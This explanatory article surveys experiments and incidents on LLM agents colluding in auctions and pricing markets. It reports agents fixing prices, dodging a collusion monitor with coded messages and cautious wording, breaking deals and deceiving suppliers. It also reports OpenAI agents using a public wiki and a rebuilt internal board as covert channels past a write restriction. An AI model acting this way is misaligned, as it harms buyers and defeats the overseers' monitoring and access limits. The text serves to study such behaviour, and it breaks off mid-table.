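*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a double auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one order without seeing anyone else's, and could not revise it. The program ranked the bids from high to low and the asks from low to high, then paired them in that order. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

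They then varied what each agent could read before it chose its order. In the first condition, an agent saw only its own value or cost. In the second, it also saw a ranking of the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. In the third, it saw every trader's exact value or cost, so these were no longer private. The orders stayed hidden in all three conditions.

This extra text had a large effect. With exact figures instead of rankings, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64.1 percent of the possible gains from trade, down from 94.6 percent. Sellers asked for higher markups over their costs and buyers bid further below their values, so many profitable trades failed. Both sides lost money, so this isn't collusion, but it shows how much a program can change a market through what it writes into separate calls.

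Other experimenters have adopted Fish and colleagues' architecture. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reproduces it with the same prompts and notes, then tests ways to reduce collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses a similar market in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. Its agents also keep their own plans and insights and cannot send messages.

The architecture also makes it easy to rerun an experiment from the middle. Everything an agent carries from one round to the next is text, so an experimenter can save it, change one part and run the remaining rounds again. Fish and colleagues replaced agents' plans this way to see how the new plans affected prices. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) restarts different versions of an experiment from the same saved history, so a difference between them must come from what the experimenter changed, not from how the collusion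 began.

### Cached computation and stored conversations

Companies that host models often reuse earlier computation to save time, which can look like a leak between calls. A model computes intermediate numbers for each token as it processes a text. In most language models, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If A's and B's texts open with the same page of auction rules, the numbers for that page are the same in both calls, so the host can save them from A's call and reuse them in B's.

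Reusing the numbers only makes B's call faster, because it would have computed the same numbers from its own text. A's private value comes after the shared page, so the reused numbers don't depend on it. If the value came earlier, the two texts would differ from that point on, and the host could not reuse anything that followed. The calling program might detect that B's answer arrived faster, but a model answering a plain call can't measure the time.

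*Judged in Company* mentions a more flexible method, in which a system saves the numbers a model computes for each piece of text and combines them in later prompts. The numbers for each piece are computed without the others, but the model's answer can draw on every piece in the prompt. A saved copy of A's notes can therefore affect B's answer only if somebody includes it in B's prompt.

Saving whole answers is riskier. To cut costs, a program may save each answer and return it whenever it receives an identical request. In the first round of a repeated auction, two agents with the same value, the same instructions and no history send identical requests. The second agent would receive a copy of the first one's bid instead of a fresh random choice, and the two would look perfectly coordinated. No private information would have passed between them, but the third premise of the argument for isolation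 would be false.

Unlike all of these, a stored conversation adds text to the call. If each agent has its own, it does the same job as private notes. If the program attaches both agents to one stored conversation, A's value, reasoning and bid become part of B's context, even though there are still two calls. Memory features that collect facts from earlier chats and add them to later ones can cause the same problem less visibly when both agents run under one account. An experimenter who uses such features has to check the complete text that reaches the model, including whatever the host adds.

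Some systems share the conversation among agents by design. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes group-chat systems for scientific simulation in which a manager sends every message to every agent. The agents have different roles, but a market built this way would have no private values or notes, however many API calls it made.

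## Collusion when agents can exchange messages

Agents in separate API calls can still exchange messages if the program delivers them. The program copies what agent A writes into agent B's next call, and B's reply into A's next call.

Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Two bidders who agree to bid 2 can each still gain by bidding 2.01. But patient rivals could sustain many prices, and they can use messages to choose which one to aim for. They can also share private information. The bidders with values of 8 and 6 had to leave the winner to a coin toss when both bid 0. If they tell each other their values, they can let the bidder with 8 win, although each has a reason to exaggerate.

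### Five sellers with a private line

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers who could message each other with sellers who could not. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had a cost of $80. Each agent could trade at most one lot per round for 30 rounds. The program matched bids with asks at midpoint prices, as in Erdogan and colleagues' double auction. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1 and kept its own notes.

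Agrawal and colleagues took $90 as the competitive price. Any price between $80 and $100 would leave five willing buyers and five willing sellers, so they used $90 by convention because it splits the gains evenly. The program drew opening bids from $80 to $85 and opening asks from $95 to $100, because an unusual first offer could influence prices for the whole session.

In the messaging condition, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it before making their next ask. The instructions didn't suggest what to write. Buyers couldn't message each other. There were ten sessions with messages and ten without.

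A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each seller's tendency to coordinate from 1 to 4 based on the seller's reasoning. It wasn't given the messages, so it rated sellers with and without messaging on the same kind of text. The scores were clearly higher for sellers who could exchange messages. Their asks also stayed above 90 on average and moved closer together over the session, whereas sellers without messaging stopped asking for prices above the competitive level after the first ten rounds.

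The sales results were different. The table includes three further conditions in which the sellers could also send messages. Its last column roughly estimates units sold by dividing total profit by the average margin over the cost of 80.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total seller profit (95% interval) | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 613 (385 to 919) | 79 |
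| Messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 451 (381 to 521) | 43 |
| Messages, oversight | 86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | 365 (258 to 481) | 58 |
| Messages, urgency | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 378 (200 to 593) | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | 450 (326 to 579) | 28 |

With messages, the average trade price was 2.81 higher, but the intervals overlap, and ten sessions per condition are too few to rule out chance. Total profit was lower, again with overlapping intervals, because the number of trades fell by almost half while the margin on each trade rose by only about a third. The sellers apparently held out for high prices, and the buyers, who were also language models and could also wait, refused to pay them.

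An experiment therefore needs separate measures of coordination and of successful collusion. Messages and reasoning show whether the sellers tried to coordinate, and similar asks suggest that they carried out the plan, but only trade prices and profits show whether it succeeded. Attempts matter too, because an agreement to fix prices is usually illegal even if it fails. A failed attempt can also do harm, since each missed trade in this market costs the buyer and seller a combined $20.

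The choice of buyers may matter as much as the messages. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 sellers with messages against a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet buyers, total seller profit was 603 instead of 451, a difference almost as large as the one between having messages and not having them. When all the sellers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they were more willing to compromise with buyers and traded at an average of 88.63, versus 91.44 for the GPT-4.1 sellers.

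The agents were also told that round 30 was the last, which in theory makes any threat of punishment useless. The sellers' restraint must have come from something other than a careful calculation of future rewards.

### Pressure from a boss and an overseer

In the urgency condition, each seller's prompt ended with a message from its chief executive. It warned that management was tracking the average price of the seller's closed trades and would decommission a seller that didn't maintain healthy margins. Coordination scores were very high from the start, and trade prices rose to about 96. One seller told the others that "seller unity continues to be our strongest tool for maximizing profits."

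Profits were lower than in the sessions without messages, so messaging was a poor way to raise them. But the chief executive's score counted the average price, not the number of sales, so a seller could score well by trading rarely. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that each seller may have become more reluctant to lower its price, which would keep asking prices high without coordination.

In the oversight condition, another agent read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. If the overseer ever gave the top score of 4, the program limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers kept trying to collude, with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. Another seller planned its wording to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing."

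Trade prices were lowest under oversight, and the sellers' asks were less alike. The warning and the five-character limit were applied together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had little effect when the prompt also included the chief executive's message, and trade prices were then almost the same as under urgency alone.

### Thirteen models and an optional chat

A 2025 experiment published on the forum LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of models in a similar auction. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, each aiming to maximise cumulative profit. They submitted sealed offers, saw past trades, and could message anyone on either side through a system described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp. The prompt contained no hint about coordination and allowed agents to stay silent, but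 it described risk checks as somebody else's job, which may have made the agents less cautious.

Sellers running on many of the models made detailed agreements. Some proposed a minimum ask and urged the others not to undercut it. Others took turns. A Gemini 2.5 Pro seller assigned asks of 65, 66 and 67 to the three sellers so that all of them would trade at high prices, and a Grok 4 seller suggested rotating who would get the highest bid.

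The share of games with serious signs of collusion, meaning a score of at least 7 out of 10, ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. DeepSeek R1 was at 71 percent, Claude Opus 4 at 36 percent and GPT-4o at 23 percent. Some of the quoted games appear under two models' names, so different models evidently played together. A model's rate may depend partly on which other models were in its games.

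The scores are also weak evidence because they came from a single language-model judge, OpenAI's o3, which was one of the thirteen models tested. o3 gave 9 out of 10 for repeated appeals to fix prices, so a high score doesn't mean anyone accepted the proposal, let alone kept to it.

The judge also scored deals between a buyer and a seller as collusion. In a variant where sellers couldn't message other sellers, a Claude Opus 4 seller arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 52. The low ask and the high bid improved both traders' chances of a match. The judge scored this deal 9 out of 10, even though the buyer agreed to the price and the deal was not coordination by sellers against buyers. It may still have been unfair to the other traders.

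Repeating the judgement would not solve this problem, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Agrawal and colleagues had their own judge score 500 rounds ten times each, and the scores agreed almost perfectly (0.948 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but this shows only that the judge was consistent. Having people score a sample of games would be a better check.

The LessWrong experiment also reports no comparison of prices or profits with games without chat. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that the group had pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83, but without such a comparison, readers can't tell how much of that rise came from the agreement.

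### Sellers who post prices

Agents that set prices for customers can also agree on a price floor quickly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers put three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin."

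The researchers then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes both versions as collusion but gives no price levels or profits for either. Competing sellers with equal costs can also charge the same price, so it would help to know how far the matched price was above cost.

Being able to communicate did not always help Anthropic's agents. In another experiment, they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

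In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), Neves and Bussmann of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, report prices and profits for a simulated market with and without messages between sellers. The market had two sellers with a unit cost of 2. The competitive price was 6 and the monopoly price was 8. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or on Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, and the prompt encouraged them to explore different prices. In some runs, the agents talked to each other before setting prices.

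Each firm earns 3,200 per round at the competitive price and 3,600 at the monopoly price, so we can calculate the collusion index from the published average profits.

| Agents | Median prices without messages | Median prices with messages | Index without messages | Index with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English prompts | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Gemini, Portuguese prompts | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 0.89 | −1.18 |
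| Sabiá-3, Portuguese prompts | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

In all three pairs of runs, the firms earned less when they could talk than when they couldn't, and less than they would have earned by competing. Neves and Bussmann write that Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when the agents could communicate, but according to their figures it did worse. They report that communicating agents took about 150 rounds to move above the competitive price, which helps explain the low average profits. They chose representative runs for the comparison, so the figures can't show how much results vary from run to run.

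The same agents appear to be colluding when judged by their conversations alone. In round 17, one English-language Gemini agent asked the other about price collusion, and they agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents in the next round. By round 119, one was insisting that "explicit collusion is off the table", while the other was looking for ways to coordinate without "raising any red flags."

If two sellers agree by message on the size of their next price increase, they are colluding explicitly, even if they call it "mutual understanding." Neves and Bussmann ask whether such exchanges could count as a concerted practice, a form of coordination that competition law can prohibit even without a formal agreement.

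### Agreements and betrayals in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents can break the agreements they make. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has published many examples from a simulated vending business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The Arena version puts several agents' machines at the same location, so they compete for customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents in one such test could email each other under pseudonyms.

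The online summary *Andon Labs* quotes a version of the prompt in which "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" after a year. This threat resembles the chief executive's in the double auction, but here an agent also has to beat its rivals. An agreement that enriches everyone equally doesn't improve any agent's rank, so betrayal is more tempting than it would be in an ordinary market.

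In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, Futurism reported. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, considered whether agreeing on prices was collusion that someone might report. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes reasoning in which the model noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors. The model then accepted the agreement and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they left the agreed price, a kind of punishment that can hold a cartel together.

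When Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a price agreement, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*.

The clearest case of an agent breaking a price agreement dates from July 2026. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, describes a game in which all the agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and gave it a chance to take the other agents' customers.

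TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined several price schemes and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point, Claude identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

Buyers would need to see prices over the whole year to know whether they had lost money. Counting agreements would be misleading, because these agents made enough of them to look like a stable cartel and broke enough to look like fierce competitors.

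In September 2026, a newer group of models did not collude at all. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four Arena games between them. GPT-6 Sol won three and finished with $10,530 on average, while the other two finished with about $8,000 each. All three deceived their suppliers, so the lack of collusion was not a sign of general honesty. Four games are too few to show that newer models no longer collude, especially as Fable 5 had formed more cartels than Opus 4.8 a few months earlier.

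### Does a chat channel invite collusion?

These experiments may produce the behavior they are meant to measure. If an experimenter gives competing sellers a private channel and little else to discuss, prices are the obvious topic. Agrawal and colleagues themselves expected capable models to take the channel as an implicit nudge towards collusion. Threats of shutdown also encourage collusion. The rates in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often agents would collude in real markets.

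Real agents often need to send messages to do their work. The shopkeeper agent that Anthropic ran in its office had a messaging tool, and the agents in Project Deal bargained in a chat channel. An agent that can email a supplier can usually email a competitor too. The Arena is a fairer test of this than a setup with a channel reserved for sellers, since its agents also have suppliers to deal with and a business to run. Even without a channel, agents that see only market results may still collude tacitly.

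In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that ten of twelve models accepted two secret tools almost every time they were offered, one for private messages and one for strategic hints. The agents were free to decline, and the offer described each tool as unfair to the other players.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer that called the tools unfair. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the message channel every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58 percent of the time. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, the larger models nearly always refused.

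The tools worked only if a chosen partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 always accepted the message channel, but it formed an alliance only 30 percent of the time, mainly because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. When alliances formed, the partners did better and the other players did worse. In a bluffing card game, small open models used the channel to reveal their cards and promise not to challenge each other, and their average score roughly tripled.

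These games had no prices or customers, so they provide little evidence of how much collusion would cost a buyer. They do show a problem with testing an agent by asking it to join something openly labelled unfair. A competitor's agent could describe a price-fixing proposal as "sharing market information", and an agent that had passed the test might still accept.

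## Shared memory, tools and websites as channels

Agents can communicate without a messaging tool if one of them can write something where another will read it, such as in a notes file, a database, a web page or any other record that a tool can edit. When an agent looks something up with a tool, the program adds the result to the agent's context, where it can affect the next bid like any other text.

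An agent's own memory is text that only its own later calls read, like the private notes in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The agent can use it to continue a strategy from round to round, but not to pass anything to another agent. Common memory is text that one agent can write and another can read. An agent can use it to send a proposal, an acceptance or a threat, even if its designers meant it for routine data such as delivery times. A database with a separate folder for each agent is still common memory if the agents can open each other's folders.

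### A suggestion on the supplier's page

Suppose a supplier sells one pallet of goods a week in a first-price auction, and two firms' agents, A and B, each value a pallet at 10. Each agent has its own API calls and private notes, and the bids are sealed. But both firms use the same purchasing service, which keeps a page of notes about the supplier, such as its delivery days and how to return the packaging, that both agents can read and edit.

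1. In week 5, both agents bid 10, the competitive bid. After the auction, A adds a line to the page: "Bids of 2 are enough for this supplier."
2. In week 6, B looks up the delivery day before bidding. The tool returns the whole page, so A's line is now in B's context.
3. B bids 2. It risks nothing, because winning at 10 would have earned it nothing. A follows its own suggestion and also bids 2.
4. B adds "Agreed, 2 is enough" to the page. A reads this in week 7, and both bid 2 again.

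B has received A's proposal and A has received B's acceptance, so this is explicit collusion, even though neither agent had a messaging tool. If A had written its line as an innocent remark about the supplier, it would have reached B by the same path.

Separate API calls don't prevent this, because B's input now includes A's line. An experimenter can test whether the line affects B's bid by changing it from 2 to 5 and seeing whether the bid changes too.

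| Change | Can a suggestion from A still reach B? |
|---|---|
| Erase A's private notes | Yes, because the line is on the page |
| Replace A with a new agent | Yes, and the new agent can read it too |
| Stop B from editing the page | Yes, and B can reply through its bids if the results are public |
| Delete A's line | Yes, because A can write it again |
| Remove all numbers from the page | Yes, because A can hint at a price in words |
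| Let only the supplier edit the page, and delete the agents' old lines | No |
| Give each agent its own copy, which the other can't read | No |

If only the supplier can edit the page, both agents still get the delivery information, but A can no longer use the page to suggest a price to B. The page might move both bids in the same direction, as a public price guide can. The restriction works only if it applies to every tool the agents have.

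### Agents that met on a public wiki

In 2026, OpenAI's agents got around a restriction that should have let them read the internet but not write to it. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity was on DSE wiki, a German-language programming wiki with only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had timed tasks that involved looking up answers online.

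The agents first managed to post on the wiki on 24 May, starting with lists of links useful for the tasks. In mid-June they began to write to each other directly, ask for answers and pool their results. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) adds that they continued after the site's administrator began deleting their pages. It reports roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits, while Reuters reported more than 15,000.

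OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In its full statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to other misalignment cases it had already shared. It also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases, and promised a framework. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior.

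The statement didn't include the date OpenAI learned of the posts. Von Arx and colleagues found that the first visits to the wiki from OpenAI-related internet addresses were on 21 June. The agents stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few edits in early July, so OpenAI probably intervened.

The agents were sharing answers, not fixing prices, and Von Arx and colleagues could see only their posts, not the reasoning behind them. The case therefore provides no evidence about how often agents would collude in a market. It shows that separate runs of a model can share information through a place their developers never intended as a channel. Blocking that place might not have stopped the sharing, since Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also reached 12 other websites.

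Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two earlier cases. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. In the other, agents had set up a message board inside one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI cleared it without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Deleting A's line from the supplier's page would likewise fail, because the agents could re-create it.

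Anderson thinks OpenAI's agents probably wouldn't have found that internal message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The two bidders would read the supplier's page even without such a motive, because reading it is part of their job.

### What an agent's own memory preserves

If the supplier takes over the page and deletes everything the agents wrote, both agents may still bid 2, because each has copied the figure into its private notes. Closing a channel prevents new messages, but the agents keep any they have already saved.

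*Sticky Collusion* tests how much that matters, using a joint task rather than a market. In each episode, two agents called Alice and Bob each check a piece of Python code for bugs. They send each other two messages of up to 200 characters, then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so the only permitted verdict is to reject.

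The rewards encourage the agents to break this rule. An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly, so accepting usually earns points. The experimenter, Joshua Cahyono, counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

Each agent kept a full transcript of its past episodes, including the messages it had received, the reasons given for verdicts, and its private reflections. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and resumed from it with one thing changed. He used 15 histories from each of three models, and both agents in a pair ran on the same model. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

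| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward continues, unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one partner replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
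| Reward continues, one partner replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward stops, old chat removed | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private reflections removed | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, verdict reasons removed | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never rewarded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs never started colluding without the reward, but most continued after it ended, even when every episode began with a notice that it had ended. The notice seemed to reduce collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents, but collusion fell in only 8 of their 15 histories, so this could be chance. The penalty made little difference unless an audit message identified the rule the agent had broken, and even then only GPT-6-Luna agents mostly stopped colluding.

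Wiping both memories ended collusion in all 45 histories, but removing part of the memory was much less reliable. Without the old chat, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding, while DeepSeek pairs kept colluding as before. The five Gemini pairs whose collusion had begun with an explicit agreement still colluded in 96 percent of episodes without the chat, compared with 22 percent for the other ten. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated their agreements elsewhere in their memories. If so, clearing a message log may leave the agreement in the agents' notes.

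In a smaller test, five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes. After the reward stopped, they colluded in 24 percent of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that. With full memory, the rate was 72 percent in both periods. The collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, so remembering those episodes seems to have sustained it.

Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair by wiping its memory and keeping the other's. If the reward had stopped, the new agent always rejected, so the pair no longer colluded. The agent that kept its memory still accepted 73 percent of the time with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new made no difference.

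While the reward remained in place, replacing one agent often stopped the collusion only briefly. It resumed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When Cahyono replaced both agents, it resumed that quickly in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent used a different model.

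Apart from a full wipe, the most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and gave Alice faulty work from Bob to check. Alice remembered the earlier collusion but accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

### What may carry over to markets

These percentages don't estimate how long a price agreement would last. A seller that keeps its price high while a new rival undercuts it loses customers in every round, so it has a stronger reason to stop than an agent in the joint task, which loses nothing by accepting when its partner rejects. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that took longer might give up more easily. In a small follow-up, where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, the collusion nearly ended when they were told that the reward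 had stopped.

Some of the behavior also looks more like habit than agreement. None of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs made an explicit agreement. In a side test, an auditor asked agents that had been colluding whether the complete log had arrived. They answered truthfully all 60 times, although their partners lost 10 points as a result. Bidders who had agreed to bid 2 would have more reason to protect each other.

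The role of memory is more likely to carry over. If a pricing agent has written "keep the price at 8" in its notes, that line is in its context in every later round, whoever its rival is. By contrast, earlier research that Cahyono cites found that collusion between Q-learning pricing programs breaks down when they meet a new rival, because each program has fitted its strategy to the one it trained with. If one firm replaced its language-model agent, the other firm's agent could keep following its own old notes.

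Cahyono tried to test this in two markets using GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable answer, because new agents didn't start by competing. In the first, a two-seller market with Fish and colleagues' instructions, three of five pairs reached prices around the monopoly level. Cahyono then ran 10 more rounds per pair, 30 in total. Prices were in that range in all 30 rounds when he kept both agents, in 9 when he replaced one, and in 1 when he replaced both. But the new agents opened above the monopoly price, so replacing an agent ended the collusion without making prices competitive.

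The other market was a version of Agrawal and colleagues' double auction. In four of the five sessions, the agents were trading at about the competitive price of $90 or below it, and no seller could gain by undercutting, so the sellers' identical asks were not evidence of collusion. When Cahyono wiped the sellers' notes and chat, the sellers read the public record of past trades and kept their asks at the last price.

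## Tacit collusion between agents that see only market results

Agents that can't exchange messages and have no shared notes or web page can still learn about each other from the market, because each one sees the prices or bids of earlier rounds, or at least its own sales. An experimenter can limit this channel but can't remove it without removing the market.

Researchers first found high prices under these conditions with Q-learning programs. Calvano and colleagues explain that sceptics expected the problem to fade as AI improved and programs got better at finding the competitive price.

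### Bidders with no way to punish

Similar programs can also push bids down. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid, in steps of 0.05, for an item that each valued at 1. Over 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the programs learned to bid competitively in second-price auctions, but their bids averaged only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

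These programs kept an estimate of what each bid was worth but no record of the last auction, so they could not punish a rival for bidding more. The low bids came from the way they searched for better bids. Suppose both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction and one tries 0.25. It wins every time and has no reason to bid higher than it must. The other program starts losing and tries other bids. When the two programs next bid the same amount, that amount is likely to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other program's bid, so it gains nothing by lowering its own bid to the lowest one that wins.

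The bids became competitive when the auctioneer also revealed the lowest bid that would have won. Each program could then calculate what any other bid it might have made would have earned. Once its rival bid 0.25, the calculation showed that 0.20 would have earned nothing, so the program stopped treating 0.20 as a good bid. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

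### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish and colleagues put language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, with a separate API call for each agent. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. The agents had to learn about demand from their sales, and nobody told them that their rival was a program.

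Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different pricing strategies. They differed in a few lines:

- The "profit prompt" repeated that the goal was profit and warned against actions that "undermine profitability".
- The "undercutting prompt" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

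Neither prompt mentioned price wars or retaliation. Under both, prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive price of 1.47. They were clearly higher under the profit prompt than under the undercutting prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Under the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and each firm earned 28.62 per round. This gives a collusion index of about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit of 22.29 and 1 is the monopoly profit of 33.75.

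Fish and colleagues gave each prompt to new agents and asked whether pricing below a competitor typically means selling more. All 20 answers for each prompt were "Yes". The extra line in the undercutting prompt therefore gave the agents no new information about demand, but it seems to have changed what they paid attention to.

Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed above the competitive level when demand changed at random from round to round and when one firm had a better product. Prices were still high when one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, but the agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less. An agent that keeps its price high can therefore lose profit to a rival that is slightly more willing to cut.

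### Putting a price war into the notes

Agents with the profit prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. This could be a reason for their high prices, or it could just be how a model describes a price it would have chosen anyway. Fish and colleagues tested this by changing the notes:

1. They returned to one of the 42 finished runs, at a round between 2 and 13.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a sentence from another run, such as advice to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". They also erased the agent's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan.
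3. They asked the model for a price again and compared it with the price in the original run.

They tried each of three sentences about price wars on both agents in all 12 rounds of every run. The 3,024 new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. With four sentences about undercutting instead, the new prices were 0.038 lower.

The words in the notes affected prices. Erasing the insights might have changed prices by itself, but it can't explain why one kind of sentence raised them and the other lowered them. The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 under the profit prompt, probably because agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars.

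However, 0.039 is only about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The test also covers only early rounds and measures one price at a time. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fear of a price war is therefore one cause of the high prices, but the experiment doesn't rule out others.

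### How strongly the sellers responded to each other

Agents that collude in the narrow sense must also respond to price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depended on the previous round's prices, using rounds 101 to 300. For the profit prompt, they found

price = constant + 0.484 × (own last price) + 0.103 × (rival's last price)

The constant differs between firms and runs. For the undercutting prompt, the two coefficients were 0.280 and 0.022, and the second was weakly significant.

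If a rival cuts its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt charges about 0.01 less in the next round, then moves roughly halfway back in each later round. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over time. Agents with the profit prompt responded more strongly and for longer, and also charged the higher prices.

But a response this small would not deter a firm that calculated its profits. Suppose both firms charge 1.92, and one cuts its price to 1.82 for a single round. Under this market's demand formula, the firm that cuts its price earns about 4.3 more in that round. If the other firm responds as the equation predicts, the firm that made the cut loses only about 1 in total over all later rounds, so the cut is profitable.

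A large price cut might provoke a much stronger response than this average, which comes mostly from ordinary price movements. The agents may also have expected harsher punishment than they would have received. The results with the notes fit that explanation, since an agent that avoids price cuts because it expects a price war may never find out how its rival would respond. This is clearly collusion in the broad sense, but the evidence for collusion in the narrow sense is weaker.

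### Do better models compete?

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the profit prompt in 21 runs. The table compares the results for which they report averages. For one row, they changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is better than later profit.

| Agents | Average price | Average profit per firm | Collusion index |
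|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
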